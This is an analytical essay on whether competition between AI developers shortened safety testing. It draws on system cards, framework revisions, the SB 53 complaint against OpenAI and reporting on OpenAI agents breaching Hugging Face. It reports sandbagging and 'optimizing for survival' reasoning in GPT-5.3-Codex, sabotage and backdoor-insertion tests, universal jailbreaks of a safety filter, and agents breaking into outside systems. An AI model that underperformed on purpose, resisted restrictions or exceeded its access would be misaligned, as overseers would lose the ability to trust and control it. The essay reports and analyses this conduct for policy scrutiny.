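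Most of those measures appear to have been missing for the first six weeks. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch, states that Grok 4 had no meaningful guardrails when it came out in July. It also reports that the model still gave instructions for making the nerve agent sarin in the week after the card appeared, and stopped doing so some days later. This is one hostile critic's account, but it is consistent with the system instructions xAI later published, since the refusal instructions were apparently added in late August.

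If the account is right, xAI either ran the biology tests before July, as Hendrycks's statement implies, and released the model without the filters that the results showed it needed, or ran them afterwards and released the model without knowing it needed filters. The public record does not show which happened. In the first case, xAI failed to act on its test results rather than shortening its testing. Google's reviewers said Google also failed to act on their findings about Bard in 2023.

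According to the same post, xAI changed the card on 21 or 22 August. The original version credited the UK AI Security Institute with tests showing that Grok 4 was worse at hacking than a human professional. xAI removed the institute's name but kept the conclusion and left the date on the card as it was.

It is hard to say how much of this was due to competition. Grok 4 came out four weeks before GPT-5, and xAI was trying to catch up with older companies. No employee has said that xAI launched earlier or tested less because of a rival's plans. The AI Lab Watch post suggests another explanation, that xAI had too few safety staff to do much more. Competition can also keep a safety team small, if a company spends its money on catching up, but that budget decision would have been made long before July.

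xAI's test for misalignment was also weak. Its new safety framework allowed deployment if a model lied less than half the time on MASK, a benchmark that compares what a model says under pressure with what it says when asked plainly. In one item the model plays a marketing assistant at San Diego Zoo, and a visitor asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. A model that says yes is exaggerating for its employer, which tells a tester very little about whether it would work against its developers. Grok 4 scored 43%. A week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a programming model, and reported a score of 71.9% in its card. The company did not acknowledge that this broke its own rule. It argued that the model was less capable than Grok 4 and that few people would use it as a general assistant. A published card was no guarantee that a bad result would delay the release.

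### Cards since the autumn of 2025

Google now usually publishes a model card around the time of launch. DeepMind's list dates the Gemini 3 Pro card to 18 November 2025 and the Gemini 3.1 Pro card to 19 February 2026, the days those models came out. These are the dates of the latest updates, so they don't establish when the first versions appeared. The Gemini 4 Argon card is dated 13 October 2026, the day the model became generally available according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*. Google had announced Argon two weeks earlier with restricted access, so it may not have entirely stopped tying documents to the stage of a release.

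Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish a transparency report by the time they deploy a new frontier model. The requirement probably helped, although Google began improving before it took effect.

xAI changed more. It dated its next cards 19 September 2025 for Grok 4 Fast and 17 November for Grok 4.1, and wrote in xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) that its pre-deployment testing was "largely similar" to that for Grok 4. By xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), published on 7 April, it had added an automated alignment audit, in which a program builds scenarios that tempt the model to misbehave. It had also given outside evaluators an early version to check for deception and scheming, though it did not name them or publish their findings. The model was already available in xAI's apps when the card came out.

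The audit shows why the choice of tests can matter more than the date of the document. When xAI also ran it on older models, Grok 4.1 cooperated with misuse in 33% of chat scenarios, compared with 19% for Grok 4, and confirmed users' delusions twice as often. People had been using Grok 4.1 for almost five months by then. Grok 4.20 did better than both models on these measures.

Grok 4.20 did worse on other tests. On a benchmark of harmful tasks for AI agents, it complied 30% of the time, compared with 14% in the Grok 4 card. Attackers who hid instructions in its tools succeeded 33% of the time, compared with 2%. Changes in the set-up may explain part of the difference. But xAI printed Grok 4's scores beside the new ones for deception and sycophancy, where the new model had improved, and left them out of the table on misuse. xAI concluded that the model posed no significantly greater risk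 than earlier generations.

Meta and the Chinese developers have published less about safety testing, and their publications are often about capability. Nolan and Kahn reported that critics found Meta's April 2025 safety report on Llama 4 too brief. DeepSeek's original paper on R1 explained at length how the company had trained the model but contained no dangerous-capability evaluations. DeepSeek added a safety assessment to the version that *Nature* published in September 2025, after peer review. Both companies let anyone download these models, which makes testing before release more important because a developer cannot recall a downloaded file.

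The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether they disclose their training data, computing power, model evaluations and how people use the model. The average score rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, then fell to 40 in the 2025 edition, in which xAI scored 14. Part of the fall came from changes to the indicators and the addition of companies, including xAI and DeepSeek. Most of the indicators don't concern safety tests and none measures how long testing took, so a company could test its models at length and still score badly.

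### The growth of system cards

Anthropic's documents grew much longer over the same period. Its card for the Claude 3 models in March 2024 had about 40 pages, the one for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 in May 2025 had 120, and the one for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 had 212. Much of the new material concerns alignment. The Opus 4 card was Anthropic's first with a broad alignment assessment, which included tests for hidden goals, deception and attempts at self-preservation. Later cards added work on sabotage and evaluation awareness.

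OpenAI's GPT-4 card had 60 pages in 2023, the GPT-4o card had a little over 30, and the GPT-5 card in August 2025 had about 60 again. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the content changed more than the length. By 2025 OpenAI was reporting outside tests for scheming and checks of whether the model's written reasoning was deceptive, neither of which existed for GPT-4.

This growth weakens the claim that competition was reducing alignment testing. Anthropic and OpenAI competed harder in 2026 than in 2023, yet both ran and published many more alignment tests. Page counts exaggerate the improvement, because an automated audit can fill 50 pages in a few days. Models with more dangerous abilities also need more tests to provide the same level of assurance.

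Longer cards make omissions easier to see. Readers of the Opus 5 card could see which weapons tests Anthropic had skipped and why, and could disagree with the decision. The six pages on Gemini 2.5 Pro did not give readers outside Google enough information to do the same.

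## OpenAI's "code red" and the faster release schedule, December 2025 to September 2026

On 18 November 2025 Google released Gemini 3 Pro, which overtook OpenAI's models on LM Arena, the leaderboard formerly called Chatbot Arena. Fortune (2025) reported that Sam Altman declared a "code red" in a memo to OpenAI's staff on 1 December. Google's managers had used the same phrase about ChatGPT three years earlier. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, ten days after the memo and 23 days after Google's launch.

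### What the memo ordered

Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) reports that the memo called for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT and put off work on AI agents and advertising. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, in the Wall Street Journal (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), adds that Altman wanted side projects such as the Sora video generator to pause for eight weeks. OpenAI has not published the memo, but its executives discussed the code red openly. Two days before the launch, its chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, told a Fortune conference that a big part of it was trying to improve the models faster (Fortune, 2025).

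The Journal's article also explains why OpenAI was worried. Google was gaining users, and Anthropic had edged ahead among corporate clients. OpenAI had made $1.4 trillion of commitments for data centres and chips, and might be unable to pay for them if its growth kept slowing. No case of rival pressure in the record is better documented, because the chief executive named the problem and moved staff and computing power in response.

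Altman's first priority was to improve the models through "better use of user signals", and he gave the top place on LM Arena as an example of the goal. These signals are users' choices between two answers that ChatGPT shows side by side. OpenAI had used them heavily to train GPT-4o. According to the Journal's sources, early versions trained this way hardly improved on internal tests of science or reasoning, but one did far better than expected when OpenAI entered it anonymously on LM Arena. Some staff had warned that overusing the signals could make the model unsafe, but engineers kept relying on them in later updates, which made GPT-4o sycophantic in April 2025.

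The memo thus links competition with Google to training on user reactions, so competition could cause an alignment problem without shortening any test. Altman thought OpenAI had dealt with the worst effects, and the company said it had adjusted its training to keep user feedback from having too much influence.

### Was GPT-5.2 rushed?

The main evidence is in the full Journal article, which Low (2025) reposted on his blog in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*. People familiar with the matter told the Journal that executives "overruled some employees who asked to push back the model's release". The employees wanted more time to improve the model.

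That sentence describes only a request for a delay that managers refused, and the article gives no earlier schedule that would show OpenAI had moved the date forward. The sentence also does not mention safety. "Better" could include fewer harmful answers, but in an article about popularity, speed and coding customers it more naturally means quality. Altman's later admission that GPT-5.2's writing had suffered fits this reading. Search Engine Journal quotes him explaining that OpenAI has "limited bandwidth" and sometimes neglects one thing while it works on another.

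OpenAI denied that it was reacting to Google. Fidji Simo, who runs its products, told reporters that the code red had helped with the release but was "not the reason it is coming out this week in particular" (Kahn 2025, *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*). She said the company had worked on the model for many months. Business customers had been trying it for "several weeks", and Kahn infers from this that OpenAI had finished it before Altman wrote his memo.

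Simo's account of the development is convincing, since nobody builds such a model in ten days, but it is weaker evidence about the release date. "Several weeks" before 11 December might still fall after 18 November. A company can also work on a model for months and then refuse its staff another two weeks because a rival has just overtaken it, so the Journal's sources and Simo could both be right. Simo also said that OpenAI releases models only when it is confident that staff have followed the safety protocols, and no employee has publicly contradicted her about GPT-5.2.

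OpenAI was certainly competing with rivals when it released GPT-5.2, and this probably influenced the release date by making managers unwilling to wait. Nobody has identified a safety test that OpenAI dropped or cut short for the model, so it is weaker evidence that competition shortened testing than GPT-4o, whose testers asked for more time.

### The release calendar

GPT-5.2 came out 29 days after GPT-5.1, and OpenAI kept up a similar pace for the next nine months. The table gives the date OpenAI first offered each main model to customers.

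| Model | Released | Days since the model above |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | — |
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 426 |
| o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | 122 |
| GPT-4.5 | 27 February 2025 | 168 |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 48 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 113 |
| GPT-5.1 | 12 November 2025 | 97 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 29 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 February 2026 | 56 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | 28 |
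| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | 49 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Summer 2026 | 77 at most |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 77 at most |

The average gap between releases was 175 days from GPT-4 to GPT-5 and 53 days from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6 Astra. The choice of models affects these figures, but no reasonable selection would remove the acceleration. Counting GPT-4 Turbo, released in November 2023, would split the 426-day gap between GPT-4 and GPT-4o into gaps of 237 and 189 days. The table leaves out small or specialised models such as o3-mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

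The code red cannot explain all of the short gaps between releases. OpenAI had left only 48 days between GPT-4.5 and o3, well before Gemini 3 came out. According to the Journal, Altman meant to end the emergency after one more model in January, but the gaps stayed short through the spring. By then the pressure may have come from a different rival. DT Next's *High-wire act*, which draws on New York Times reporting, quotes messages in which Simo again spoke of a "code red", this time about catching up in areas where competitors such as Anthropic were dominating.

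On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. OpenAI was launching a model about every 53 days, so a given Anthropic launch would fall on the same day by chance roughly once in 50 times. At least one of the companies may well have timed its announcement to coincide with the other's, but that would not show that either cut its testing.

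In August 2026, after OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, ThePrint's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is slowing down* reported on an interview in which Altman admitted "missteps".

### What short gaps allow

When releases are 53 days apart, a six-month test cannot start after one release and finish before the next. To test the final version of Astra for six months before release, OpenAI would have needed that version by about 3 March 2026, two days before it released GPT-5.4. METR once estimated that proper elicitation would take a month, and even that would have filled the whole gap between GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4.

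But a company can spend longer testing a model than the gap between two launches, because tests can overlap. OpenAI's executives said they were developing several releases at once, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates ChatGPT after "Code Red" scramble* (2025). If a company releases a model every 53 days and tests each for six months, it has three or four models under test at any time. This is possible in principle, but it takes three or four times the testers and computing power needed to test one model at a time, and each test has to start on a version that may differ from the released one.

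OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) contains an example of such overlap. Red-teamers spent 3,526 hours attacking the Safety Reasoner, OpenAI's filter for dangerous hacking requests. They did this with earlier models instead of GPT-5.3-Codex, starting with GPT-5.2 in December and finishing with GPT-5.2-Codex in January. OpenAI acknowledged that a newer model might change some of the results, but thought a large change unlikely. This assumption is fair for a filter that works separately from the model, but weaker for tests of the model's own behavior.

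The red-teamers found six complete "universal jailbreaks", methods that made the system produce forbidden material on all six test requests, and 132 cases in which the filter missed something it should have blocked. The UK AI Security Institute, which had early access to GPT-5.3-Codex itself, developed a universal jailbreak in about ten hours of manual work. That jailbreak succeeded on 77.8% of the forbidden requests tested, with up to 200 attempts at each. OpenAI decided that the red-teamers' jailbreaks should not block the launch, because it had other layers of protection and would fix the gaps. More weeks of testing would probably have produced more jailbreaks, but OpenAI already knew that the filter could fail.

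Smaller steps between models could also justify shorter tests, but eight weeks of modest progress took GPT-5.3-Codex past a cybersecurity threshold that GPT-5.2-Codex had missed. The two models scored about the same on most biology tests, on hacking puzzles and on software tasks from OpenAI's own code. But GPT-5.3-Codex completed 12 of 15 simulated network attack scenarios, compared with eight for its predecessor. It became the first OpenAI model to pass all three of the company's cyber tests, and OpenAI treated it as "High" in cybersecurity as a precaution. OpenAI caught this change, but a company that tests only where it expects a large change can miss one like it.

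Google's "Deep Think" mode shows how a developer can rely too much on an older test. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, reports that after an update on 12 February 2026 the mode scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework promised fresh evaluations whenever an update materially increased performance. When the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies' safety promises, asked about new risk evaluations, Google first replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied, but later said it had done additional tests. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, which led Gallagher to infer that the new Deep Think had been running on an unannounced model.

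### The alignment tests in the GPT-5.3-Codex card

The GPT-5.3-Codex system card includes a good deal of alignment testing. If the faster schedule had displaced that testing, the system cards from this period should contain less of it.

Apollo Research tested a near-final version of GPT-5.3-Codex for deception, scheming and sabotage. In the sabotage tests, Apollo told the model to damage another AI model during training, for example by inserting a hidden backdoor. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.88 out of 1, up from 0.75 for GPT-5.2 and 0.66 for GPT-5.2-Codex, and did better than human specialists. These short, simple exercises measure whether the model could sabotage research if told to, but not whether it could escape detection.

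Apollo also examined what the model did without such orders. It concealed important information from users or developers about as rarely as GPT-5 did. But it sometimes deliberately gave wrong answers to questions about biology or chemistry, and in some cases its reasoning mentioned "optimizing for survival" by avoiding restrictions on its release. A model that does this may score too low on the tests used to decide which safeguards it needs. Apollo noted that 0.55% of the units of text in the model's reasoning were in non-Latin script, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5, which could make the reasoning harder for people to follow.

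OpenAI did not say how many days Apollo had, so readers cannot tell whether the work was hurried. The card shows that outside testing continued through the code red, since Apollo had scores for GPT-5.2 and both government institutes had received early access to that model. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credited OpenAI with strong external testing. It also urged the company to evaluate the risks of internal use before a model is used widely inside the company, rather than after.

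That recommendation concerns the weakest part of the card. OpenAI wrote that it had been monitoring its own staff's use of Codex for five months, but only after the fact, so the monitoring could not prevent harm. It judged this inadequate for a formal report on the safeguards against misalignment in internal use. It also wrote that it did "not currently have robust evaluations" of long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods, and had relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, a test of command-line tasks.

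The short gap between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex is unlikely to be the main cause of these shortcomings. OpenAI's framework had been in force since April 2025, so the company had ten months to prepare for its first High rating in cybersecurity. A longer gap might have helped, but OpenAI could also have assigned more people to the work at any time in those months. The unfinished tests are evidence of priorities OpenAI set well before the code red, and they became the subject of a legal dispute.

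### The complaint under California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and forbids misleading statements about compliance. Promises that OpenAI had made voluntarily therefore became legally binding.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires several measures when a model is rated High in cybersecurity, including safeguards against misalignment during large-scale internal use. Within days of GPT-5.3-Codex's launch, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards and had broken the law. Nolan (2026) reported the allegation on 10 February in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. Because the allegation concerns protections for internal use, it would not by itself show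 that OpenAI had tested the model too little.

OpenAI answered that the safeguards were not required. In a note in the system card, the company said it had "recently realized" that its framework was "ambiguous" and could seem to require them for any High cyber rating. It said it had meant to require them only when High cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. A spokesperson told Nolan that, based on substitute tests and the judgement of experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, the model had not demonstrated this autonomy.

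The dispute is over whether the framework already contained the condition about autonomy, and whether OpenAI adopted its new reading to avoid a delay. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, wrote that the text "doesn't look ambiguous to me". According to Gallagher's account for the Midas Project, Zvi Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler reached the same view. The timing also counts against OpenAI, because it discovered the ambiguity only when a model first triggered the duty. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, pointed out that the law lets a company change its framework as needed. OpenAI could have amended the text before the launch, and its critics suspect that it reinterpreted the text to avoid a delay. An honest drafting error is also possible, since the people writing the policy in 2025 may well have had the dangerous combination in mind.

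The other part is whether GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not rule it out, because an earlier and weaker model already led public benchmarks of how long a task AI can complete alone. OpenAI's own card partly supports the critics. The company wrote that the simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and the American government institute saw the model still making new findings after tens of hours of analysis. But when the security firm Irregular tested the model on attacks that required planning over many stages, the model solved none of them. OpenAI's conclusion was defensible, but it rested on tests that the company did not consider robust.

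If OpenAI's reading of the framework is wrong, the company has largely conceded the rest of the complaint, because it described its monitoring as inadequate for the report the safeguards would require. The complaint is therefore stronger than most campaigners' allegations, and a court could decide it largely from public documents.

No court has done so. The California Attorney General's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the law but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Gallagher notes that no independent body exists to settle such disputes before a model ships, and that the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. That is a small amount for a company valued at $730 billion to pay to avoid a delay.

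Johnston returned to the argument in July 2026, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. In Nolan (2026), *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, he said that the model responsible "clearly has long-range autonomy" and asked where the safeguards were now. The breach involved GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased system, so it does not prove that GPT-5.3-Codex had the same ability five months earlier. But it undermines the defence for the later models, to which OpenAI's own condition would seem to apply.

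The breach drew more official attention than the complaint had. In a letter dated 4 August, published by the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026), a group of state attorneys general criticised OpenAI for failing to confirm that its test environment was isolated. California's law did not apply to the incident, which fell outside its disclosure and enforcement rules, according to a Politico report cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Later that month OpenAI asked the state to add rules to SB 53, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*. No public enforcement action over GPT-5.3-Codex appears to have followed.

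## Safety rules that take rivals into account

The complaint over GPT-5.3-Codex concerned what OpenAI's published rules required for its own model, but the same rules also explained how OpenAI might relax its safeguards because of another company's model. Other developers have written similar passages. These passages are direct evidence on the first link, because a company gains little by admitting that a competitor could lower its standards. But they describe what a company might do, so readers have to compare them with what it did.

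### OpenAI's adjustment clause

OpenAI published version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* on 15 April 2025, four days after the Financial Times report on shortened testing and one day before the release of o3. Under the framework, a model that reaches the "High" level of a dangerous ability needs strong safeguards before release. A model that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development.

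The framework's section on "marginal risk" covers the case in which a rival develops or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. The danger would then exist whatever OpenAI did, and its own safeguards would do less to reduce it. If OpenAI could "rigorously confirm" this, it could adjust the safeguards it requires for that ability, on three conditions:

- OpenAI judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
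- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's and shares information to prove it.

In its announcement, OpenAI wrote that "we may adjust our requirements", and Fortune reported that this line drew criticism.

The first condition is weaker than it looks because once an unguarded model that helps people make biological weapons is on the market, a second one may add little to the total danger. OpenAI could therefore meet the condition most easily in the case the clause covers. The third condition only requires OpenAI's safeguards to be stronger than the rival's. Suppose safeguards were scored from 0 to 10 and OpenAI required 9. If a rival released a comparable model at 2, OpenAI could drop to 3 and still be more protective. If other companies with the same rule did likewise, the least careful developer would end up setting the standard for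 all of them.

The second condition is the most useful to outsiders because it should make any use of the clause public. OpenAI appears never to have announced using it. The known event that came closest to triggering it was xAI's July 2025 release of Grok 4, which had high virology scores and apparently few guardrails. OpenAI did not publicly invoke the clause then, or when it launched GPT-5 four weeks later.

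OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group also considers the risk already present from other companies' models when it judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI did not attach the three conditions to this judgement, so a careless rival could influence it without any announcement.

Neither passage permits less testing. Every model the framework covers must go through OpenAI's automated tests before release, whatever competitors do. OpenAI also compares the help a model gives with biological and chemical weapons to what tools available in 2021 could provide, so a rival's release cannot remove a model from the High category.

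Another change in version 2 has more to do with testing time. OpenAI wrote that it could now release better models more often and therefore needed "scalable" evaluations, meaning automated ones that could keep up. "Deep dives", such as expert red-teaming and laboratory studies, would check the automated results periodically or when the advisory group asked for them. OpenAI attributed the faster pace to reasoning models, which can gain new abilities with less training, and not to competitors. Still, it had decided in writing to fit routine testing to a faster release schedule.

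OpenAI has since published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how it meets Californian and European rules. OpenAI says the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind described its protective measures as recommendations for the whole industry and wrote that its own adoption of them might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. OpenAI's clause applies only once a rival has built a dangerous system, while Google DeepMind's wording covers rivals that merely have weaker rules.

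Meta's framework from the same month did not need a separate clause on rivals because Meta asked whether a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a catastrophic attack. If a competitor's model already gave the same help, Meta could argue that its own did not reach the most serious level. A rival's release could therefore change how Meta classified its model, whereas at OpenAI it could change only the safeguards.

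xAI set one of its limits as a fixed score on the MASK benchmark, which does not depend on what other companies do. That did not make the limit binding, since xAI exceeded it a week later with Grok Code Fast 1.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic at first rejected the idea that a rival's conduct could excuse its own. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023) defined "AI Safety Levels", sets of precautions that get stricter as models get more dangerous. It placed Claude 2 at level 2. Level 3 would apply to a model that substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to copy itself without help. Anthropic committed to pause training or delay release whenever its models were about to need stricter precautions than it had in place, and promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to do so.

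Under a footnote in the policy, Anthropic would measure a model's danger against a world without other advanced AI, because counting rivals' models would encourage a "race to the bottom". The only exception was for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that it threatened imminent global catastrophe, and ordinary commercial competition did not qualify. In such an emergency, Anthropic would consult governments and, as far as possible, explain its case to the public.

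The 2023 policy also required Anthropic to test for dangerous abilities after every fourfold increase in effective computing power, and every three months to catch improvements made after the main training. In its public history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that it finished one round of tests three days late in 2024, and that some tests lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. In October 2024 it extended the three-month interval to six months to avoid "lower-quality, rushed elicitation".

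Anthropic's admission that a deadline had made its testing worse is one of the few documented from any developer. The deadline came from its own safety policy, and the company did not mention a rival. A longer interval between rounds of tests means fewer rounds, but each can be more thorough.

### The change before Claude Opus 4

Anthropic narrowed a security requirement on 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under the level 3 safeguards. These safeguards included protection against theft of the files that make up a model. The previous version of the policy had required the company to guard against all insiders except highly sophisticated ones working for a state. Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders and any insider whom a state had compromised.

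Anthropic called this a minor revision. It argued that the biological danger at this level came from large numbers of people getting an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft, and that few employees would be able to steal the model. The argument is reasonable, but it would have been more convincing months earlier. Anthropic relaxed the standard about a week before it had to meet it, which invites the suspicion that it was not going to meet the old one.

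Nobody has produced evidence that a competitor's launch caused the change, and the requirement did not concern tests of the model's behaviour. The change does show that a company can keep a release date by changing a rule instead of cutting testing. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

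### Version 3.0

Anthropic removed that commitment on 24 February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a collective-action problem: if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research and benefit the public. Anthropic now separated what it would do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do, and would not commit to following its recommendations for the industry alone.

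Anthropic (2026) gave three other reasons in the accompanying announcement: it could no longer tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a threshold, governments had been slow to act, and a single company might be unable to put the strictest safeguards in place. It cited a RAND report that described security good enough to stop the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

The first of these reasons concerns testing. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to find out. The results remained ambiguous, partly because more powerful models are available by the time such long studies finish. Developers had therefore kept the slow test, but the pace of development had made its results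 out of date.

Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic had concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. It said that ruling this out was becoming harder and required judgements "more subjective than we would like". If the model had been able to do this work, the old policy would have required Anthropic to argue formally that it had reduced the risks of misalignment to acceptable levels. Anthropic published a report on the model's potential for sabotage anyway, but it was clearly approaching thresholds that would soon have required it to do more.

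Anthropic kept some commitments to delay, which depend on its competitors. They apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that could fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment | Must it delay? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, while it believes it has a significant lead |
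| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it does |
| A competitor has much better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

Anthropic has no duty to delay when it is level with a careless rival, although this may be the most likely situation in a close race. Even the duties in the table depend on good information about competitors, which Anthropic acknowledged it would often lack.

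Anthropic partly replaced the pledge with a Frontier Safety Roadmap and Risk Reports. The roadmap sets public goals in security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic grades itself on these goals but does not treat them as hard commitments. The reports, due every three to six months, assess the overall danger from its models. If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that rivals pose much of the same risk, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the directors, must approve the report. Otherwise the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy decide.

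In explaining the roadmap, Anthropic wrote that important safety work can be "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities". Anthropic thus admitted that competition can crowd out safety work, but it did not identify there any work it had postponed.

### Criticism and defence

Semafor reported that an Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". According to Firstpost, Anthropic also cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider. These remarks leave little doubt that rivalry influenced the new policy. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* went too far in reporting that Anthropic would not stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had released a comparable one, because Anthropic had dropped a duty to stop without promising to continue.

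The case for the change assumes that other developers would ignore a pause and that Anthropic does more good by staying at the frontier than it would by stopping. The first assumption is plausible, given how closely the leading companies follow one another. The second is harder to test, and any developer could make the same claim about itself. If they all did, none would pause, and Anthropic's original footnote had rejected this kind of reasoning to prevent that outcome.

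Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people had relied on the old promises, and that breaking them made it harder for companies and governments to trust each other in future. He still thought Anthropic had been right to announce in advance that it would not keep them. Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the change, argued that specific commitments had been a mistake from the start and that aspirational goals work better.

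In a second post, Mowshowitz called the new policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments" because Anthropic can change it at any time. He also cited Peter Wildeford's view that if Anthropic did not meet the standards it recommends to others, at least while it was in the lead, its experiment in voluntary self-governance would largely have failed.

Anthropic can reply that some of its new practices have substance. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) has more than 60 pages on misalignment in high-stakes settings, according to its contents list, covering known and hidden faults and monitoring inside the company. The company's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that in October it met a goal for automated attacks on its biological and chemical weapons filters, almost three months early. That goal concerned misuse, and Anthropic graded it itself.

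### Revisions after February 2026

Anthropic revised the policy four times between April and July. In version 3.1, it clarified that it could still pause when no rule required it to. Version 3.2 strengthened oversight by letting the Trust request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. In version 3.3, Anthropic changed the threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons to match the danger it was concerned about.

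The July revision of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, version 3.4, narrowed the threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic wants the threshold to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, so it would not count the threshold as crossed if AI tools made progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise be but other obstacles kept the overall pace constant. This definition is coherent, but the threshold also determines which models count as highly capable, so the duties to delay now apply in fewer cases.

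According to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish summary of a Financial Times report, Anthropic activated part of the policy in November, shortly before its planned stock market listing. AI wrote the summary and an editor checked it, so it is weak evidence of what the company did.

### What a conditional rule proves

The clauses at OpenAI and Anthropic show that rivals' conduct can affect decisions about safeguards and delays, but not that anyone shortened a test. OpenAI has announced no adjustment, and Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". Both companies still required themselves to test their models.

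A conditional rule could weaken testing indirectly. If a bad result no longer obliges a company to stop, its managers have less reason to pay for a thorough test or wait for the results. An absolute rule could also weaken testing, because managers who know that a bad result will halt a launch have a reason to test less rigorously or interpret an uncertain result favorably. Neither effect would be visible in a published policy.

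A conditional clause is more honest than an absolute pledge if the company would not keep the pledge when doing so became difficult. Anthropic withdrew its pledge before admitting to a breach, xAI exceeded a limit it had just written, and OpenAI found that its rule on misalignment safeguards was ambiguous when a model first triggered it. Given that record, a rule that openly allows for competition is probably a more accurate forecast of how a developer will behave.

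The new policy is still a weaker promise. Anthropic credits the old one with pushing it to build better filters against biological and chemical weapons, so a pledge can change a company's behaviour even if the company later abandons it. A company can also show restraint without a pledge. In November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models to improve safety (Eadicicco, 2026).

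## Unheeded warnings at OpenAI before the Hugging Face breach, 2026

On 29 September 2026, The New York Times reported that two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives months earlier because they feared the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that OpenAI could release the models on time. The employees said that no further safeguards followed. In July, OpenAI was testing AI agents, copies of a model that work through long tasks by themselves, and the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

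The article by Sheera Frenkel, Dustin Volz and Dylan Freedman also appeared in The Straits Times as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) and in DT Next.

### What the reporters saw, and what staff told them

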